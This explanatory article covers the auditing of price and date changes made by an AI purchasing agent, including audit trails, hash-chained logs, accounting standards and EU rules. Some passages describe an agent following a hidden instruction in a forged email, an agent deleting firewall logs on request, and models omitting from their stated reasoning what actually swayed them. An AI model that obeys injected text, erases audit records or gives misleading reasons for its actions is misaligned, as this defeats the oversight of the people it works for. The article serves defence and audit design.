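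For rollback, the agencies recommend keeping earlier versions of the agent so that an organisation can return to one that worked. Restoring an earlier version may prevent the agent from repeating a mistake, but an order it has already changed to 2,150 seals stays that way until somebody changes it back and, if the supplier has accepted it, gets the supplier to agree.

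## Who can audit an agent's change, and from what record

Even after a company corrects an order, an auditor may need to find out how it went wrong. Suppose an auditor finds, a year after the pump seals arrive, that the company paid €92,000 for an order that began at €80,000. He wants to know whether people with the authority to approve the extra €12,000 did so. By then the agent may run on a different model and the manager may have left, so he depends on the audit trail, which is the record of who proposed, approved and carried out a change.

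### The record of one price change

For the change from €40 to €46, a complete record could look like this. The numbers and times are invented.

| Question | Entry |
|---|---|
| What changed? | Order 7315, 2,000 pump seals: unit price from €40 to €46, total from €80,000 to €92,000; date and address unchanged |
| Who or what proposed it? | The purchasing agent, from its own account, with its model and configuration versions; it acted for the purchasing manager after the supplier's email of 3 February, 09:12 |
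| Under which mandate? | Mandate 12, version 3, in force that day; the price grant, marked "waits for confirmation" |
| What did the approvers see? | A stored copy of the proposal, the supplier's email and the contract clause on steel costs |
| Who approved? | The manager at 10:40 and the financial controller at 14:05, each with a personal passkey and neither as a deputy |
| What did the ERP system do? | It confirmed that the order still matched the approved copy and set the price to €46 at 14:06 |
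| What reached the supplier? | An order change at €46, sent at 14:16; the supplier's system acknowledged it at 14:17 |

The record needs to show which version of the mandate applied, because the manager may have revised it since the change. If the current version, version 5, lets the agent accept prices up to €46 without approval, an auditor who reads only that version could conclude that nobody needed to approve the change. The record also needs a copy of what the approvers saw, because a link might lead to a contract that somebody has since edited. The last row can expose a separate fault, such as an order that stands at €46 in the ERP system when the agent's email to the supplier accepted €49.

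The log should also include refused calls. If the agent tried €49 twice before it proposed €46, the auditor will want to know why. Racioppi's Mandato design logs every decision, including refusals, with the result of each limit check. If the manager later approves something the software had refused, her approval becomes a new entry and the refusal remains unchanged. Surapani and colleagues would also keep the instruction that started the task and whatever the tools returned to the agent. Those records would help the auditor if, for example, the agent had accepted €46 because a stock query wrongly showed an empty warehouse.

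### Shared accounts and lost attribution

Suppose the ERP system records the change under PURCHASING, an account that five buyers and three agents share. The auditor cannot tell which of the eight made the change, and each buyer can deny having made it. Similarly, if someone steals a key that several agents share, the thief's changes could appear to be the work of any of those agents. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies advise developers to give each agent its own identity and keys, and to refuse any agent or key that is missing from a trusted register.

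Separate accounts are not enough to trace a change to the person who assigned the task if agents pass work to one another. One agent may read the supplier's email, a second may plan a response and a third may change the order. The ERP system logs only the third agent, which has a valid login, and the link to the manager's task is lost. Surapani and colleagues consider such a call more dangerous than one without a login, because it looks legitimate. They cite a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and Strata in which only 28% of organisations could trace their agents' actions to a human sponsor in every environment.

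A company can reduce the problem by giving each task a number that every agent and system must log. The systems also need synchronised clocks, or the auditor may find an approval that seems to come a minute after the change it approved.

### When an accurate log misleads

Suppose a forged email contains a hidden instruction to postpone every delivery by five days, and the agent moves the delivery date for the seals to 6 March. The log shows that the purchasing agent changed the date under a valid mandate and within its limits. All of this is true, but an auditor who reads it will probably think the purchasing department wanted the delay. The logs looked normal for the same reason in the procurement scenario that the cyber agencies describe.

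The auditor needs to know what led the agent to make the call. Surapani and colleagues describe a research system, PCAS, that records what each step depended on, so a reviewer can look for the cause of an action as well as the action itself. For the seals, this would tie the new date to the forged email. The record is less helpful if the agent had 40 emails in its context, because it may show that all 40 could have influenced the call but not which one did.

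Comparing many records can also reveal the attack. A five-day delay on one order looks ordinary, but 30 such delays within an hour across unrelated suppliers look unusual.

### How a hash-chained log works

An agent that can edit the log can remove evidence of what it did. In another of the cyber agencies' scenarios, an insider asks a software-update agent to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs." The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it. The agencies therefore recommend that agents have no write access to logs, and that any request to delete audit records wait for a person's approval.

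An administrator may still have that access. A hash chain makes the administrator's edits visible by giving each record a code that depends on the record and on the code before it:

h₍ᵢ₎ = H(h₍ᵢ₋₁₎ ∥ r₍ᵢ₎)

Here r₍ᵢ₎ is the new record, h₍ᵢ₋₁₎ is the previous code, ∥ joins the two, and H is the hash function that turns the result into a new code. Real hash functions take too long to work out by hand, so the example uses a toy one that multiplies the previous code by three, adds the price in the record, and keeps the last two digits. The chain starts from a code of zero.

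| Record | Calculation | Code |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The agent proposes €46 | 3 × 0 + 46 = 46 | 46 |
| 2. The manager and controller approve €46 | 3 × 46 + 46 = 184 | 84 |
| 3. The ERP system sets the price to €46 | 3 × 84 + 46 = 298 | 98 |

Suppose an administrator later changes the second record to €49, to make an overpayment look approved. The auditor repeats the calculation:

1. The second record now gives 3 × 46 + 49 = 187, so its code should be 87. The log still has 84, and the edit is exposed.
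2. If the administrator has also replaced 84 with 87, the third record gives 3 × 87 + 46 = 307, or 07. The log has 98.
3. If the administrator has replaced that code as well, the whole chain is consistent again and ends in 07.

At this point the auditor cannot detect the edit from the log alone and needs a copy of the old final code that the administrator could not reach. To provide one, the company regularly sends the latest code to an independent timestamping service, which signs it together with the time. If the service signed 98 at six o'clock and the chain now gives 07 at the same point, the chain must have changed since. Racioppi plans to use qualified timestamps, which carry a legal presumption of integrity in EU member states.

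The toy function is easy to cheat. An approval of €146 in the second record would give 284 and therefore the same code, 84. With a modern hash function, it is practically impossible to find a different record with the same code.

If the timestamp service signs a code every hour, an administrator has up to an hour to delete a record, rebuild the chain and have the false version signed. Racioppi acknowledges this and suggests shorter intervals or a second party that also signs. The chain also cannot show whether a call was never logged or whether a logged statement is true.

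The auditor can look for missing records by comparing the log with the ERP system's own history. Every price change in that history should have an entry in the log. Racioppi plans a similar test, in which he would deliberately cause faults and measure the share of completed calls that appear in the log. He counts anything below 100% as a defect. But a refused call never changes the order, so this comparison cannot detect deleted records of refusals. To find those, the auditor would need a third source, such as a separate count of the calls the agent sent.

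### The agent's explanation of its own change

The agent may attach a reason to its proposal, such as "The contract lets the supplier pass on higher steel costs." When the enforcement point lets the call through, it writes a log entry that records the action. The agent's reason, however, is text from the same model that chose the action, and the reason may have played no part in that choice.

Researchers at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models questions with a hint at the answer and looked at cases where the hint had changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning in only 25% of those cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Newer models have replaced both, and test questions differ greatly from supplier emails, so the percentages are a poor guide to any purchasing agent today. The results do show that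 a coherent explanation can leave out what changed the decision. For the seals, the omitted factor might have been a line in the email about the plant having to stop.

Running the agent again does not show the auditor why it accepted €46 either. The cyber agencies point out that an agent may act differently on an identical prompt, partly because of randomness in the model, so it might refuse €46 on the second run.

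An agent's explanation deserves no more weight in an audit than an employee's answer. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) supervises the auditors of US public companies. Its standard for auditing internal controls, *AS 2201*, ranks four kinds of evidence from weakest to strongest: asking staff, watching them work, inspecting documents, and performing the control again. Under the standard, asking alone is never enough to conclude that a control works.

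The agent's explanation still belongs in the record, marked as the agent's own statement, because the approvers read it. It can also give the auditor something to check. If the agent cited a clause on steel costs, the auditor can look for it in the contract. The cyber agencies recommend software that flags differences between what an agent states it will do and what it does. Such software would catch an agent that announced a new date and then changed the price, but not one that made the change it announced and gave a false reason for it.

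### Who should audit

The manager granted the mandate and approved the price, so if she audited the change, she would be judging her own decisions. If the steel clause turned out to be ambiguous, she would have a motive to read it generously. The controller has the same conflict over the approval, and the technician who configured the agent has it over the configuration. Somebody else has to draw the conclusions, but all three can answer the auditor's questions, and the manager knows the supplier, the contract and the plant better than any auditor.

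Under AS 2201, external auditors may use work by a company's internal auditors or other staff, depending on how competent and objective those people are. They should not use the work of anyone with low objectivity, however competent.

Internal audit is the natural choice to review agents regularly because it can see the mandates, the ERP system and the log, but it is less independent if it reports to the same executive as purchasing. The external auditor must be independent of the company, but mainly checks whether the accounts are reliable and will rarely examine an individual order, such as one for seals. Under AS 2201, the external auditor's procedures are not part of the company's internal control, so the company can't count them as an extra safeguard.

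The supplier has a stake in a dispute about €12,000, but it holds evidence the buyer could not have altered. If the buyer claims that the email asking for €46 was forged, the supplier's mail server may show whether the supplier sent it. The buyer should not hand over its whole log, since the log may contain rivals' prices and the highest price the manager would have accepted. Racioppi wants to offer sealed extracts for such cases. An outsider could check a timestamped log without trusting the company that keeps it, though the extract would be only as complete as the log.

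### What US rules on internal control require

Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a US law of 2002, requires a company's annual report to include a report on its internal controls. In that report, management must accept responsibility for adequate controls over financial reporting and assess how effective they were at the end of the financial year (OpenJurist, *15 USC 7262*). The company's outside auditor must also report on that assessment, although PolicyRisk notes exemptions for newly listed "emerging growth" companies and for smaller ones. The auditor's report is now generally required where investors hold at least $75 million of freely traded shares, according to Mondaq's *The SEC’s Proposed Simplification Of Filer Status*. The law would affect the buyer of the pump seals only if the buyer files annual reports in the United States.

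AS 2201 defines internal control to include reasonable assurance that the company spends money "only in accordance with authorizations of management and directors". An agent that can raise prices without anyone's approval is a problem under that definition, even though neither the statute nor AS 2201 has a special rule for AI agents.

The auditor assesses whether the company has a material weakness, meaning a reasonable possibility that its controls will miss a material error in the accounts. A single overpayment of €12,000 would hardly count at a large manufacturer. If the company paid €92,000 and its books show €92,000, there may be no error in the accounts at all. The manager can therefore learn very little from a clean opinion about whether her agent stayed within its mandate. But the auditor could object to an agent that can change every order in the company, even if it has made no mistakes,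 because auditors applying AS 2201 judge a weakness by what could go wrong and how much money is exposed.

Much of the standard is easy to apply to order changes. In a walkthrough, the auditor follows one transaction from its origin to the financial records, using the same documents and systems that the staff use. He could follow the €46 from the supplier's email to the payment. To perform a control again, he could use a copy of the system to submit a price change with only one approval and check whether the system accepts it.

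Under one provision, auditors need not test redundant controls "unless redundancy is itself a control objective". An auditor who regards the controller's approval as a duplicate of the manager's might therefore test only one of them. A company that uses dual authority should state in its documentation that the purpose of the control is to require two independent approvals.

Fewer companies may soon need the outside check. In May 2026 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US listed companies, proposed to limit it to companies that have been reporting for at least five years and have at least $2 billion of freely traded shares. Mondaq's *SEC’s Filer Status Proposal* reports the SEC's estimate that about 81% of reporting companies would not meet these requirements, although they account for about 6.5% of the total value of such shares. Many of these companies are already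 exempt, and Gibson Dunn's *SEC Proposes Amendments to Streamline and Recalibrate Filer Status Determinations* puts the newly exempt at 26.7%. Under the proposal, which is not yet final, companies would still have to keep internal controls and tell investors how well they work, according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC Proposes Scaling Back Auditor Testing of Fraud Safeguards* (2026). Their own staff would therefore do more of the testing.

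### Whether Article 12 of the EU AI Act applies

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically over their lifetime, so that people can trace what happened. Racioppi presents his log as a way to meet this requirement, but it probably does not apply to most purchasing agents. Surapani and colleagues explain that whether a system is high-risk depends on its intended purpose and on the Act's Annex III, whose fields include employment and critical infrastructure but not purchasing. Even within those fields, the Act exempts some systems that do narrow procedural or preparatory work, unless they profile people.

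The answer could change if the company gave the agent another job. An agent that also scored buyers on their performance might come under the employment heading, and one that ran part of an electricity network might come under critical infrastructure. The postponed duty for such systems starts in December 2027. The Act would then require traceability, but not a hash chain or any other specific technique.

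A company that keeps the record for the seals therefore does so mostly for its own reasons. It may need to prove what it agreed with a supplier, or find out which other orders a forged email affected.

### Sampling or testing every change

Auditors traditionally test a sample. If a share p of all changes broke the rules, the chance that a random sample of n changes contains at least one of them is about

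1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A small sample of changes can show that a control often fails, but it will usually miss a rare fraud. If one change in 20 lacks a second approval, an auditor who samples 60 changes has a 95% chance of finding a violation. If only one in 1,000 is fraudulent, the chance of finding a fraud falls to about 6%, and the auditor would need to sample nearly 3,000 changes for a 95% chance.

Software can test every change against the formal rules. It can confirm that each price increase has two approvals from different people, that the mandate was in force, and that the price in the order equals the price they approved. The audit software should not reuse the enforcement point's code, because a bug that let a bad change through would also pass it in the audit. A person has to read the file to judge whether €46 was a fair price or whether the controller opened the contract, so the company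 still needs to review a sample of changes, some chosen for their risk and others at random. Under AS 2201, auditors should vary their tests from year to year so that staff cannot predict them.

How much testing is enough also depends on what the auditor tests. The enforcement point applies the same rule the same way every time, so a few well-chosen tests can provide much of the evidence the auditor needs, as long as nobody can change the software unnoticed. AS 2201 generally treats automated controls as lower risk on that condition. The agent and the approvers are less predictable, so fifty correct proposals from the agent, or fifty careful reviews by the controller, are weaker evidence about the next one.

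Under AS 2201, an auditor has to test a control directly and cannot infer that it works because no errors have been found. A single failure does not by itself show that a control is ineffective, because an effective control does not have to work perfectly every time.

### Confidentiality and data protection

A full record of the €46 change contains a contract, a supplier's prices, the names of several people, and the minute each approver decided. Someone who copied a year of the log would know what the company pays for everything. The log also shows how long the controller spends on each request, which could reveal careless approval but also amounts to monitoring an employee.

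Racioppi proposes storing a hash in the log in place of a sensitive value. The company keeps the price of €46 in a separate, protected file and shows it only to an auditor who needs it. The auditor computes the hash and compares it with the log. A hash of the price alone would offer little protection, because a thief could hash all roughly 10,000 prices between €1 and €100 and see which matched. The company therefore has to combine the price with a long random number before hashing it, and keep that number secret too. If it later has to erase a name, it can delete the name and its random number from the protected file, and the chain will still verify.

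Volume is another reason to log less. The cyber agencies warn that agents' logs grow large and repetitive, which makes the useful parts hard to find. Surapani and colleagues describe the option of keeping a full history for high-risk actions and a summary for the rest. For purchase orders, that could mean keeping every document behind a change of price, supplier or address, but only the basic entries for a three-day delay.

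The basic entries should cover every change, however small, because an auditor can discover a series of harmless-looking increases only if each is in the log. The company also needs to decide how long to keep the documents. If it deletes the supplier's email after six months and the supplier disputes the price after a year, the auditor will know that two people approved €46 but not what persuaded them.
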